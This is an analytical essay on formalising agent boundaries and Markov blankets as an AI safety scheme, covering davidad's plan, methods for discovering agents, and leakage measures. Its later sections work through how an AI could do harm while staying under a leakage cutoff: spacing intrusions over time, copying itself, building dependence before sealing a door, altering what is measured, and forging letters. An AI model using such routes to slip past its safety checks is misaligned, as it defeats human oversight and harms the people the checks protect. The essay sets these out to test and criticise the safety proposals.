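If a person's boundary includes their house, the entry rule would count many acts that nobody minds as violations. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* (2024) suggests grading acts by whether the boundary survives them. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm, stealing an object from their house, and entering a closed country illegally are violations, but the boundary remains. Injecting a deadly poison, burning down the house, and overthrowing the country's government destroy the boundary, which the post calls dissolution. It argues that preventing dissolution is more important for keeping agents safe than preventing violations.

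A commenter on *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* tested the scheme on three friendlier acts: talking someone into a vaccination, eating a host's food at dinner, and visiting a country as a tourist. The commenter asked whether intent, degree of harm or a feeling of safety was supposed to distinguish these from violations. Consent probably does, since in all three somebody agrees to the boundary being crossed.

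Consent helps less when nobody can give it. Suppose a house is on fire and its owner lies unconscious inside. A passer-by who breaks a window to reach the owner violates a boundary drawn around the household to keep that boundary from dissolving. An AI that weighed violations by their severity would break the window, while an AI forbidden to violate any boundary would stay outside. Weighing severity adds another setting, however, because someone must decide how many minor violations are acceptable to prevent one dissolution.

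Grading could also catch some of the harms that a narrow boundary misses. Starvation eventually destroys a person's boundary even though nothing crosses it, so a rule against causing that destruction by any means would forbid cutting off people's food or sunlight. But that is nearly a rule against killing, and an AI could follow it without knowing much about boundaries.

### Persuasion

davidad treats the last two of the seven acts differently because of who shaped the buyer's behaviour. Someone who merely offers a bad trade exploits a tendency that was already there. Someone who shows the advert may have created the tendency. If the advert influences people in roughly the way that human interactions typically do, davidad's test permits it, and only an unprecedented "superstimulus" would pierce the boundary. He conceded that the existing patterns in advertising are already "pretty bad", and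 called this a weak point of the whole concept. The concern is greater with superpersuasion, the ability of an AI to change people's minds far more effectively than any human could.

Resizing the boundary does little here, because an advert arrives through the eyes and ears, which even the smallest boundary includes. The outcome depends instead on which messages count as normal, and the critic's dilemma recurs in setting that range, even within a single channel. If engineers derive the range from the messages people receive today, it will include the most manipulative adverts now in circulation. If they make it much narrower, it may exclude a frightening but accurate medical warning.

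davidad suggested two additional criteria. The blunter one forbids autonomous superhuman systems to communicate with people at all. Isolated AIs of roughly human ability would inspect every proposed action and could reject any that carried a meaningful message. This would stop the manipulation, but it would also stop the AI from telling someone that their house was on fire. A reader thought such a ban was probably unrealistic, since rival countries were already using these systems as economic weapons and advertisers had a direct incentive to violate boundaries.

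The other suggestion was to adopt a criterion for deception that another writer, Mariven, proposed. To apply it, an AI would have to model people's mental states as beliefs about the world, which davidad said was not entirely scientifically accurate. He asked for more work and for different approaches.

Lakin's instinct is to strengthen the potential victim. He thinks that in most everyday cases, people who find someone's speech distracting should become less distractible. Other people's boundaries are hard to know, and anyone who accepts whatever boundaries others declare can easily be exploited. He makes an exception for an airhorn blown into someone's ear, where society agrees on whom to blame. *Protecting agent boundaries* applies the same idea to manipulation, proposing AI assistants that filter potentially adversarial information for people. With such a filter, people don't have to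 settle whether a given advert is a violation, but someone must still decide what to filter out, and a person whose information an AI filters depends heavily on that AI.

### Doses

In a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, an AI safety organisation, asked which toxins, such as carbon dioxide and ethanol, one person may feed another, and how much of each, before it becomes a boundary violation. A strict entry rule forbids any amount, and a cutoff measured in bits is no better at setting a limit.

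Suppose a coin toss decides whether a host adds ethanol to a guest's drink. The guest can't taste it, but it shows up clearly in the blood, and the boundary consists only of the senses. The result of the toss can then be read from the blood, so the infiltration is one bit whether the dose is a spoonful or enough to kill. Infiltration falls towards zero only when the dose is so small that the blood's natural variation hides it. The cutoff therefore separates detectable doses from undetectable ones, but doctors need to separate harmful doses from harmless ones, which depends on the drinker's weight, age and liver.

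Small doses can also add up. One commenter on Lakin's essay imagined AI systems that each release a little toxic gas. One system's release would be negligible, but a billion of them could make the planet uninhabitable. A limit on each act would allow all of these releases. The separate goal of a hospitable atmosphere, which davidad proposes, would not allow them all, provided that it applies to the total concentration of gas and that all the systems share it.

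In his comment, Miyazono guesses that boundaries which emerge without anyone choosing them may be enough for everything related to preserving life, but says that preferences become relevant in corner cases. He mentions euthanasia as well as toxins. If a person's bodily boundary is defined by continued metabolism, ending their life at their own request might always count as a violation.

### Cancer

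*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) quotes davidad's remark that his plan probably could not keep people from dying of cancer, because treating a tumour inside the Markov blanket would conflict with preserving the boundary. With the patient's consent, an AI could treat the tumour without this conflict, as a surgeon can, but the boundary rules would not require it to.

Some cancers begin when something crosses the body's boundary. An asbestos fibre enters the lungs decades before it causes a tumour, so an AI that released asbestos could violate the boundary even though the tumour itself is internal. The boundary rules would forbid the release but would not help people who had already breathed in the fibres.

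Whether a tumour is internal also depends on the scale of the boundary. *From Cancer to AI Alignment* (2026) draws on a view of cancer as a problem in how cells scale up into collectives. If each organ or cell had a protected boundary, a spreading tumour would violate its neighbours' boundaries, and a night-watchman would have to stop it. But the night-watchman would also have to protect the tumour's cells, and to stop the immune system from killing infected cells, which it does all the time in a healthy body.

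### Whether the dilemma covers every membrane

Beyond the examples, the critic claimed that no reasonably precise definition of a membrane could both be useful for analysis and come close to guaranteeing safety. Someone replied that this was a claim about all possible membranes, made without a step-by-step argument. There might be a membrane that admits every harmless packet of information and excludes every harmful one, and nobody had shown that there isn't.

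The reply used the immune system as a comparison, since the task is to work out from a living being which interactions it should accept. Its author still expected to need coherent extrapolated volition, an idealised account of what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, and thought of boundaries as a necessary ingredient of that account. On this view boundaries cannot replace preferences, though much of their original appeal was that they might.

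Later in the same discussion, Lakin was asked what an AI should guarantee about the system inside a membrane, and he answered that he could see only guarantees about the membrane itself. A commenter then made the dilemma more precise by conjecturing that someone would be able to prove that such guarantees usually fail. The conjecture is that if a property for the membrane is chosen at random, with simple properties more likely than complicated ones and without referring to anything inside, it will very probably be either too weak to stop an adversary from damaging the inside or so restrictive that enforcing it causes damage. "Damage" here means moving the agent towards a state that it disprefers, so far as its inside implies any preferences.

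The ethanol example fits the conjecture well. A ban on any ethanol crossing the boundary would keep a willing adult from having a drink, a generous fixed limit could allow a dose that kills a child, and a limit suited to each person requires knowledge of what is inside the boundary. But the conjecture is a counting argument, so a proof would only show what most properties are like, and engineers don't choose properties at random. Nearly every random string of code fails to sort a list, yet programmers write sorting programs every day. The commenter acknowledged recent criticism of counting arguments and concluded only that researchers must do better than random choice.

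The definition of damage is also open to challenge because it measures harm by the agent's preferences, whereas davidad wants to prevent catastrophe and is willing to leave many preferences unsatisfied. A rule that occasionally kept people from having a drink would be too restrictive under the conjecture, but it might be acceptable if it helped people survive a dangerous period.

The dilemma rules out very narrow and very wide boundaries. Under the entry rule, a boundary at the senses leaves almost everything a person needs unprotected, and a boundary the size of Ohio makes ordinary life impossible without general consent. The dilemma is a much weaker objection to a moderate boundary supplemented by other rules. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that protecting boundaries would not be sufficient for safety, so showing that a membrane alone can't guarantee safety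 does not refute him.

A boundary at the skin covers more harms than it first appears to if the entry rule protects everyone. One commenter objected that an attacker could harm a person by killing their family, but that would violate the family members' own boundaries, so nobody's boundary needs to extend around their relatives. Allowing entry with consent permits vaccinations and handshakes. Goals for food, water and air cover the burned crops and the darkened sun, although each goal needs a threshold, such as how much lead is tolerable in drinking water. The concrete would require something more, perhaps a guarantee that people can leave their homes.

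Persuasion is harder to add to the list. Laboratories can measure lead in water, and an inspector can check whether a door opens, but no comparable test shows whether an AI has changed someone's mind by fair means.

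## Does the setting change how many agents are found?

An AI that receives only sensor readings can't start by asking how far someone's boundary extends, because that would assume one person is there. Before it can respect anyone's boundary, it has to work out how many agents produced the readings and which readings belong to which agent. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, and the number of agents found usually depends on a setting.

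### Searching for agents without labels

Gunnar Zarncke, who runs the German alignment nonprofit aintelope, published a method called Unsupervised Agent Discovery in December 2025. Foresight Institute's 2026 project listing, *Gunnar Zarncke*, includes the aim of giving regulators a way to detect agents without relying on what the designers say.

Zarncke starts from the idea that labeling variables presupposes which agents exist. A programmer who names a variable "player1_position" has already decided that there is a player 1 and that the variable belongs to it. Labeling works for familiar agents, but it could miss one spread across many computers.

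To try out the method, Zarncke simulated a number of simple agents, each a controller that switches between a few states, in a shared environment, and recorded all their variables. The program then works as follows:

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, grouping variables that share a lot of information.
3. Test whether each cluster has a boundary with leakage of at most ε.
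4. If the tests fail, reduce N and sort again.
5. Label the variables in each cluster as inputs, outputs or inside, and everything else as environment.

A stricter cutoff can never increase the number of agents the program finds in a given recording. When a test fails, the program tries again with fewer clusters. Any clusters that pass at 0.05 bit also pass at 0.1 bit, so the stricter cutoff can only make the search run longer and end with fewer clusters.

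Suppose Ana and Ben share a flat, and Carl lives next door. Ana and Ben each leak 0.08 bit, mostly to each other, and the leakage between their flat and Carl is 0.02 bit. At a cutoff of 0.1 bit, the program finds three agents. At 0.05 bit it finds two, one made up of Ana and Ben and the other of Carl. At 0.01 bit it finds a single agent containing all three people, which is close to a trivial boundary because almost nothing is outside it.

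When Zarncke set the cutoff as low as was practical, simulated agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted quickly merged into one. Zarncke thought this made sense because such agents are not causally independent, and concluded that the boundary of an effective agent is never perfectly tight.

In principle, Zarncke would choose the cutoff that minimises "predictive regret", meaning how far forecasts of the inside from outside variables fall short of the best possible ones. The cutoff would then be calculated rather than guessed, but someone would still have to decide which forecasts matter and over what period. This rule also differs from making the cutoff as low as possible, which caused the merging.

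Zarncke describes the results in words, without giving the value of ε, the number of agents simulated and recovered, or an error rate. The write-up also doesn't show how the count changes as the cutoff moves, which is the most important omission for safety. If the method counted ten simulated agents as ten over a wide range of cutoffs, the choice within that range would be nearly harmless, but if it did so only in a narrow range, a small mistake in the cutoff could cause several people to be counted as one agent.

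The program also needed many samples and misclassified variables that seldom changed, so Zarncke rewrote the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. But many things about real people change rarely. An allergy might cause a reaction once in ten years, and a program that had recorded someone for a month would leave the allergy outside that person's boundary. Someone under anaesthetic hardly changes at all, so the activity filter might discard most of their variables.

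### One solar panel or many

The program also identified several separate solar panels as a single agent when they all responded to sunlight in the same way, and the group passed the blanket test. The cutoff had little to do with this result, which came from the program grouping variables by shared information before testing them. Each panel would presumably have passed the test alone as well, because once an observer knows what a panel's own sensor registers, looking at the other panels doesn't improve a forecast of what that panel will do.

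Unlike people, copies of an AI model often behave identically when given the same input. Functional decision theory, an account of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, counts such copies as one agent by design. As Critch points out in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, an agent that reasons this way draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function and considers them all itself.

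An experimenter could separate the panels by shading one of them. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on interventions like this. Under that definition, agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right to look for cheese. The experimenter changes how slippery the floor is, or where the cheese tends to be, and sees whether the mouse chooses differently.

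A solar panel would probably fail this test, because it would keep tilting towards the sun even if tilting no longer produced power. So the same row of panels could contain one agent, several or none, depending on the method.

Zarncke considers interventions promising but leaves them for later work. Interventions are awkward for an AI that is supposed to respect boundaries, because prodding people in order to locate their boundaries could violate those boundaries.

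Zarncke also wants to use the method to measure cooperation. For agents X and Y, the proposed index is

κ = b × p × ρ / c

Here b is X's benefit per bit of information about what Y does, c is Y's cost per bit disclosed, p is the probability that Y's cooperative act reaches X's senses, and ρ is how closely X and Y are related, measured by the information they share. The conditions favour cooperation when κ exceeds 1. But κ can only be calculated for two separate agents, and a strict cutoff is most likely to merge agents that cooperate closely, so the clearest cases of cooperation could drop out of the results.

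### A cell with eight variables

In *Markov Blanket Discovery via Minimum Cut*, Jonas Hallgren proposes a faster method and gives an example small enough to check by hand. Each variable is a point on a graph, and the line between two points has a weight equal to their mutual information, the number of bits each gives about the other. A minimum cut divides the points into two groups so that the lines between the groups have the smallest possible total weight.

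Hallgren's example is a simplified cell. X1, X2 and X3 are chemicals in its interior, X4 and X5 are parts of its membrane, and X6, X7 and X8 are nutrients and signals outside. The variables in the interior share about 2 bits with one another, and those outside share between 1.2 and 1.8 bits. The lines to the membrane are weaker. There are two natural places to cut:

Membrane grouped with the interior: 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 2.0 bits

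Membrane grouped with the surroundings: 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.4 bits

Hallgren prints these totals as 1.8 and 2.2 because each sum omits a 0.2-bit line that appears in the table of weights. One sum omits the line between X5 and X6, and the other omits the line between X2 and X5. Both printed totals are too low by the same amount, so the cut with the lower total is still the one that groups the membrane with the interior.

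A size penalty can reverse that conclusion. If the penalty adds λ for each variable on the cell's side of the cut, the totals become 2.0 + 5λ with the membrane and 2.4 + 3λ without it. They are equal when λ is 0.2 bit, and above that value the membrane belongs to the surroundings. The entry rule would then allow an AI to jam the cell's receptors.

This calculation assumes that somebody has already identified X1, X2 and X3 as the inside. The cut is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish the inside from the outside. If a program could call either side the agent, it would do better to choose the three external signals and protect the nutrients from the cell, because the total would be 2.0 + 3λ, which is less than both earlier totals for any positive λ.

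A single cut always produces two groups, so it can't count agents. Someone who wanted a count could keep cutting, dividing every group whose cheapest cut costs no more than some limit. With Hallgren's weights, the results would be:

| Limit (bits) | Number of groups | What the groups are |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.0 | 1 | The whole system |
| From 2.0 to just under 2.7 | 4 | The interior, X4, X5, and the surroundings |
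| From 2.7 to just under 3.7 | 6 | The interior, and each of the other five variables alone |
| 3.7 or more | 8 | Every variable alone |

No limit keeps the cell's interior and membrane together while separating them from the surroundings, as a biologist would. Separating the cell from its surroundings requires a limit of at least 2.0 bits, but any such limit also breaks up the membrane, because splitting X5 off the cell then requires only 1.7 bits, and splitting off X4 after that requires 1.5.

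### Why shared information is not leakage

Finding a minimum cut and finding a Markov blanket are different problems, though Hallgren calls them "the same problem". A Markov blanket depends on what information the inside and outside carry about each other once the boundary is known. A minimum cut depends on the graph's weights, each of which compares two variables and ignores all the others.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins. The inside holds one result, the environment holds the other, and the boundary records only whether they match. No two of these variables share any information, so every line on the graph has a weight of zero. Yet an observer who knows the boundary can work out the inside exactly by looking at the environment, so the leakage is one full bit.

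The graph can also show a connection where nothing leaks. If the membrane copies a coin toss from outside and the interior copies it from the membrane, the interior and the outside share one bit, even though the membrane separates them perfectly. Adding up the lines also counts the same information repeatedly. If three inside variables all copy one outside coin, they add three bits to the cut, although only one bit is shared.

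These problems don't show up in Hallgren's cell because every line between its interior and its surroundings is zero. That would be surprising in a real cell, whose chemistry responds to what it absorbs. Zarncke's program is safer in this respect because it uses shared information only to propose clusters, then tests them properly. But it might never propose, and so never test, an agent whose parts look unrelated when compared in pairs.

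### Choosing a scale

A working draft, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), looks for a natural scale at which to describe a system, so that nobody has to choose one. It uses effective information, the number of bits that the present state reveals about the next state when every present state is equally likely.

A broader description of a system can have higher effective information than a detailed one. Consider a system with four states, where each of the first three is equally likely to lead to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. Its effective information is about 0.81 bit. If the first three are grouped into one state, the system has two states that each always lead to themselves, and its effective information rises to 1 bit. The draft argues that natural selection pushes the boundaries of agents towards the scale where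 effective information is highest. It supports this with reasoning and diagrams, but no experiments.

The method then looks for a network that fits the system's behaviour at that scale, with a penalty λ for complexity, so it still has an adjustable setting. Picking only the best scale can also miss agents. If a company scored higher than its employees, the method would find the company but not the employees.

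Beck and Ramstead don't commit to one scale, and their algorithm can divide the same system in more than one way. In a Newton's cradle, a ball swings in from one side, the middle balls stay almost still, and a ball swings out on the other. The algorithm most often labelled the moving balls on both sides as the object and the still balls as the environment. In the next most common labelling, the still balls were the boundary, a ball moving on one side was the object, and a ball moving on the other was the environment. They observe that people also see the cradle in both ways.

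In Beck and Ramstead's simulated cell, the algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The membrane and the nucleus each appear twice because they change as the cell develops, and the whole cell does not appear. Beck and Ramstead say that such labels are useful for prediction and need not have deeper significance. That standard is sensible for physics, but a label that is excellent for prediction can still be a poor guide to whom an AI should protect.

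### Agents that move

Sam Eisenstat raised a more basic objection, which the alignment researcher Abram Demski published in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023). Lakin's summary, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, illustrates it with a grasshopper that may hop in one of two directions, depending on what it senses.

Suppose each variable in a model describes a small region of space at a particular moment, and the model includes a grasshopper that could hop in either of two directions. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables, so the same set has to work whichever way the grasshopper hops. A blanket large enough for both hops contains empty air, while one that covers only the regions certain to contain the grasshopper loses it when it jumps. Choosing the blanket after seeing where the grasshopper lands doesn't help, because any set of variables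 is a blanket for an observer who already knows what happened.

The problem does not arise for an agent that stays still or moves predictably, but few interesting agents do. A modeller could add a variable that follows the grasshopper wherever it goes. Demski answered that such a modeller has already found the grasshopper and doesn't need a Markov blanket to locate it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that this notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity computed from the original variables, as long as the inside and outside are independent once that quantity is known. For example, it can include the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. He granted that the simplest set-up still lacked a way to specify where the agent is.

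Demski accepted the reply and marked the post as no longer endorsed, but still had the reservation that computed quantities may have no clear place in a diagram of cause and effect, and Critch needs causes to tell inputs from outputs. Lakin removed the criticism from his main essay after three other researchers also told him they disagreed with it.

The reply seems right, but it makes the choice of variables a much larger setting. When a woman crosses a city with her guide dog, a modeller can track the surface of the woman, the dog, or the pair. All three are legitimate quantities that move with what they describe. Leakage might favour one of them, but only over the alternatives the modeller thought to include.

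A size penalty is a weaker constraint here than it was with fixed variables, because a modeller can pack any number of measurements into one computed quantity. For example, a boundary that encoded the contents of an entire household could have a size of one.

### What merging and splitting do to protection

If a strict cutoff merges two people into one agent, it removes the protection each had against the other. Suppose a night-watchman AI treats a married couple as one agent, and the husband poisons the wife. Nothing has crossed the couple's boundary, so the AI has no more reason to intervene than if the wife had a tumour.

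davidad's scoring rule would even register an improvement. Say that the wife is the worst-off citizen, at −4 because of her husband's violence, and everyone else is at 0. The watchman's score is then −4. When the couple become one citizen, the violence becomes internal and the score rises to 0, although nobody has helped her.

Consent, which Critch ties to an agent's own decision rule, fails in a similar way. If the couple's rule lets either of them agree for both, the husband could authorise an injection for his wife.

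A program like Zarncke's might also put a person and a machine in one cluster. Someone who talks to an AI assistant all day may share more information with it than with any human being. If the program grouped the two, anything the assistant did to its user would count as internal to the cluster.

Splitting causes the opposite problem, because it creates claims for parts of a person. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and examines whether it could consist of several subagents, such as desires to eat, sleep and play. It combines the subagents' distributions by logarithmic pooling, which raises each subagent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiplies them together for each outcome, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

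A person who is equally likely to eat or sleep can be described as two subagents, one that gives eating a probability of 0.8 and one that gives it 0.2. With equal weights, each option gets the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.4, which rescales to one half. Subagents at 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same result. The paper proves that one agent can be divided this way into any number of distinct subagents, and that someone who has already named a few can keep them and add more.

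The theorem suggests that we can't tell how many agents a person contains from their behaviour alone. But it is about beliefs and preferences, and doesn't show that each subagent has a Markov blanket. If every subagent had a claim to protection, helping a smoker to quit could violate the boundary of the subagent that craves cigarettes, even if the smoker had asked for help.

How much this matters depends on how an AI combines the claims. If it added up violations, dividing one person into ten parts could give that person ten times the weight. davidad's rule uses the lowest score instead, so extra parts add no weight, but one part doing badly could still determine the overall score.

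### Families, friendships and companies

It can be correct to count agents at several levels at once. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, use Markov blankets to argue that the mind's boundaries are nested and sometimes extend beyond the individual. Critch likewise wants AI to respect humanity as a whole, as a living system. On such a view, a couple can be an agent and each partner can still be one too. The merging in Zarncke's program is harmful because the larger agent replaces the smaller ones.

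Families are strong candidates for agents because they share food, money and plans, deal with schools and landlords as a unit, and put much of their effort into staying together. But an AI that protected a family's boundary as well as its members' boundaries would sometimes have to choose between them. For example, a teenager who tells a teacher about violence at home is using their own active boundary, speech, to reveal what the family has kept inside.

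A friendship fits Critch's fourth condition at least as well as a sealed flask does, because two friends have shared memories that outsiders can't see and make decisions that keep the friendship going, such as when to meet next. The friendship's boundary is much harder to find, because the friends spend most of their time apart and everything they do together passes through their separate bodies. If the friendship still counted as an agent, advising someone to leave a cruel friend would help destroy an agent.

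Companies have clearer boundaries than either. Orders and payments come in, products and contracts go out, and governance rules keep the organisation running when its staff change. When an employee leaks documents to a journalist, that is exfiltration, because the information bypasses the company's official outputs. An AI that protected companies as strictly as it protected people would have to stop the leak, even if the documents showed that the company was poisoning its customers.

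Because davidad mainly wants to protect humans, his AI would not need to discover how many agents there are. People could give it a list of the people to protect, and the settings would affect only where each person's boundary lies. An AI could also protect several levels at once and give each a weight, but someone would have to choose the weights.

Human bodies are easy to count, so a list of people would avoid most of the merging and splitting described here. A list would help less if people ever decided that some AI systems deserved protection, because a model may run as thousands of copies on many computers, and no one has settled whether those copies are one agent or thousands.

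## Can an AI do harm while staying under the cutoff?

Even with a list of the people whose boundaries it should respect, an AI still needs a limit on how much it may leak across each boundary. A slightly wrong limit may do little damage if nobody is looking for its gaps. But an AI that searches for the best plan the limit allows is much more likely to find them, even if it has no wish to hurt anyone.

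Suppose an AI compares a thousand plans for running a chemical plant. All of them keep leakage below the cutoff, and five poison the neighbours by a route that the measurement misses. A random pick would be one of these five 0.5% of the time. But if the five are the cheapest because they save on filters, an AI told to minimise costs will always choose one of them.

### Bits and harm

A single bit of leakage can decide whether someone lives, as with the guest's spiked drink. Large leaks can also be harmless. A passing lorry jostles molecules throughout a person's body, mostly without the person noticing, and an exact record of those movements could take thousands of bits.

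Rare harms produce especially little leakage. Suppose an AI gives each person a fatal dose of a tasteless poison with probability 1 in 1,250. If nothing else leaks, the infiltration for each person is about 0.0094 bits, which is under a cutoff of 0.01. In a population of eight billion, this AI would kill about 6.4 million people. If the AI were certain to poison everyone, the infiltration would be zero, because an observer would already expect the poison. davidad's test avoids this zero result as long as its simplified model of a person comes from ordinary life, because that model would wrongly predict that people survive.

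Computer scientists met a similar problem in quantitative information flow, the study of how much of a secret a program reveals through its public output. Researchers tolerate small leaks because even a password checker can't avoid them, since rejecting a wrong guess reveals that the password is something else. Many measured these leaks with mutual information, as Critch does. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Geoffrey Smith (2009) argued that a measure of leakage is useful only if it helps to calculate how much danger the secret is in, and that mutual information often doesn't.

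The table applies three of his example programs to a secret number of 128 bits, with every value equally likely.

| What the program reveals | Leakage by mutual information (bits) | Chance of then guessing the secret in one try | Leakage by Smith's measure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole number if it is divisible by 8, otherwise only that it isn't | 16.17 | About 1 in 8 | About 125 |
| Always the last 17 bits | 17 | 1 in 2¹¹¹ | 17 |
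| Always everything except the last 3 bits | 125 | 1 in 8 | 125 |

A cutoff of 16.5 bits of mutual information would accept the first program and reject the second, even though the first reveals the whole secret one time in eight and the second leaves an attacker with almost no chance of guessing it. Mutual information is an average, and *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that an average suits an engineer who will use a channel many times but not an attacker who gets only one look. An average doesn't suit a potential victim either, because a single poisoning can be fatal even if the average harm is low.

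Smith's own measure starts from V, the probability of guessing the secret correctly in one try. He defines uncertainty as log₂(1/V) and leakage as how much the program's output reduces that uncertainty. For the first program, the uncertainty drops from 128 bits to about 3.

Smith doubts that any single number can cover every threat. His first and third programs have almost the same score, but the third is worse if the attacker may guess several times, because eight guesses always suffice. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the first might be worse, because the attacker knows when they have the answer and can avoid guessing when they don't. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) argues that even the ranking of Smith's first two programs depends on the assumed probabilities. If everyone already knows that the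 secret isn't divisible by 8, the first program reveals nothing new, but the second still makes the secret easier to guess.

Smith can relate leakage to danger because he defines the danger as someone guessing the secret. Engineers could similarly assign a degree of harm to each possible change in a person's body, but they would then have to know what is bad for that person.

### Many small leaks

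An AI could work around each method that *«Boundaries», Part 3a* allows for combining leaks over time. Suppose the method is a plain average and the cutoff is 0.01 bit per step. One 10-bit intrusion, enough to pick one instruction out of 1,024, averages 0.001 bit per step over 10,000 steps and passes. Nine more intrusions of the same size within those steps would bring the average to exactly 0.01, which also passes.

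A maximum rule catches such an intrusion, but it permits 0.009 bit at every step, which can total 90 bits over the same period, enough to spell any sequence of 19 letters. Under a discounted average, an AI can stay under the cutoff by waiting. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, a 10-bit intrusion at the first step adds 0.1 bit to the average. The same intrusion 230 steps later adds slightly less than 0.01 bit.

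Many small leaks can do as much damage as a large one if what leaks in accumulates. The body clears a little alcohol within hours but stores lead for decades, so small doses of lead add up. A long series of intrusions might also end a person's sovereignty, even if the boundary survived each one. *Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* counts that loss of sovereignty as dissolution.

Leaks can also add up across AIs. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives the example of a billion systems that each release a little toxic gas. Suppose the gas in a sealed hall becomes lethal at 1,000 grams, and 1,200 AIs release one gram each. If any one AI had released nothing, the remaining 1,199 grams would still have killed everyone. Under davidad's test, which counts only the difference each AI's action makes, none of them has pierced anyone's boundary. Critch's measure can register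 the gas because it treats the environment as a whole, but it doesn't show which AI should stop.

A limit on each AI also gives an AI a reason to copy itself. If each AI is allowed to leak 0.01 bit, a hundred copies are allowed to leak 1 bit in total. The amount the copies are allowed to leak would therefore also depend on how agents are counted.

### Changing the person, then the measurement

An AI can change the circumstances that a leakage measurement depends on. In davidad's test, pouring concrete around a person who is already imprisoned adds no error, so an AI could cause some harms in two stages, first making a person dependent and then exploiting that dependence.

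Suppose an AI offers to deliver everything a woman needs, free of charge. davidad would probably not count this as a violation, as long as she has the usual control over whether to accept. Before the deliveries, she went out nine days in ten, so a simplified model fitted to her habits gives a probability of 0.1 that she stays in on a given day. If the AI sealed her door at that point, the model's error on the first day would be log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits, compared with a model that knew about the door. After several years of deliveries, she goes out only one day in a hundred. The updated model gives a probability of 0.99 that she stays in, so the first-day error from sealing the door would be only about 0.014 bits.

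A model of what she could do, rather than what she usually does, would still register the sealed door. davidad's simplified model seems to be this kind of model. But abilities fade too, and someone who has hardly walked for ten years may no longer be able to reach the street.

Dependence on an AI is more dangerous when everyone shares it. One critic imagined an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. Neither stage obviously fails davidad's test, because people accept the services willingly and the test doesn't count omissions. A defender of boundaries suggested that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would amount to theft, but this wouldn't cover an AI that had made no promise.

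A better remedy is to compare the whole plan with a world in which the AI carried out neither stage. In that world the woman still goes out and people still know how to grow food, so the comparison counts the full loss. But it becomes less reliable the longer the AI has been operating, because nobody can observe what forty years without it would have been like.

An AI could also reduce the measured leakage by adding something to the boundary. Suppose it gives a wristband to the person who faints from the odourless gas. The wristband silently records the gas, and the engineers treat it as part of the passive boundary, along with the person's phone. An observer who knows the wristband's reading can't predict the fainting any better by also testing the air, so the infiltration is now zero, yet the person faints as often as before. An entry rule would do better, since the gas changes the wristband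 without consent.

### Harm through the senses

Under a bypass rule, even a cutoff of zero permits harm through the senses. For example, an AI could send a diabetic woman a forged letter from her doctor telling her to triple her insulin. The letter would reach her through her eyes, so it would cause no infiltration. davidad's operating conditions would hardly help, because a forged letter looks much like a real one.

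A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggested that an agent could be harmed even if nothing recognisably harmful crossed its boundary. To understand a hostile environment, the agent has to build a model of it, and the model itself could do the damage, much as a programmer might reconstruct a computer virus from clues and then run it at home. The commenter thought that, in an environment run by a superintelligence that doesn't filter what people receive, the only responsible course might be to go "completely blind for a very long time", which few people would want.

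### Steve and the minds he never hears about

An AI can harm someone without crossing their membrane. Thomas Cederborg gives an example in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024). Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knew before the AI was built. The AI uses Bob's memories to work out what sorts of minds Steve would care about, then creates such minds and makes them suffer without telling Steve. It takes no information from inside Steve's membrane and changes nothing he does or experiences. Infiltration and exfiltration are therefore both zero, so no cutoff would prevent the harm.

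Whether it harms Steve depends on one's view of welfare. If only experiences matter, nothing bad has happened to him. If a person's life goes worse when the things they care about go badly, Steve has been harmed, just as he would be if his children died on the other side of the world and nobody told him. On either view, the AI has harmed the minds it created. If those minds had protected boundaries, the AI could not hurt them without violating one, but a list of humans to protect would leave them out.

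Cederborg accepts that designers could close this particular gap, but worries that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve would find others that no human could think of, just as it might escape from a box after people had sealed every exit they could find. A membrane that reliably protects Steve must therefore stop the AI from wanting to hurt him, which means it has to cover the decision about which preferences concerning Steve the AI adopts. Cederborg calls this the Extended Membrane feature.

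The argument is about an AI that acts autonomously, takes its goals from billions of people, applies the same rules to everyone and gives each person the same kind of membrane. Under those conditions, a membrane can't cover everything its owner cares about, because two people may, for example, care deeply about the same historical monument and want different things done with it. Cederborg argues that extending each membrane to the AI's preferences about its owner creates no such contradiction.

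The Extended Membrane feature is necessary but far from sufficient. Cederborg illustrates the difference with Gregg, a fanatic who thinks any AI must torture heretics, by which he means most people. Gregg's approval of a design is reason enough to reject it, but his disapproval shows very little, because he would also object to an AI that tortured everybody. Similarly, designers can discard a membrane that clearly lacks the feature, but the feature alone isn't enough reason to trust a membrane.

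An AI with no preferences about Steve could still kill him as a side effect of something else, and the feature doesn't address this. The feature also brings preferences, now the AI's, back into a theory that was meant to avoid them. Somebody would have to check those preferences in a system that might be clever enough to hide them.

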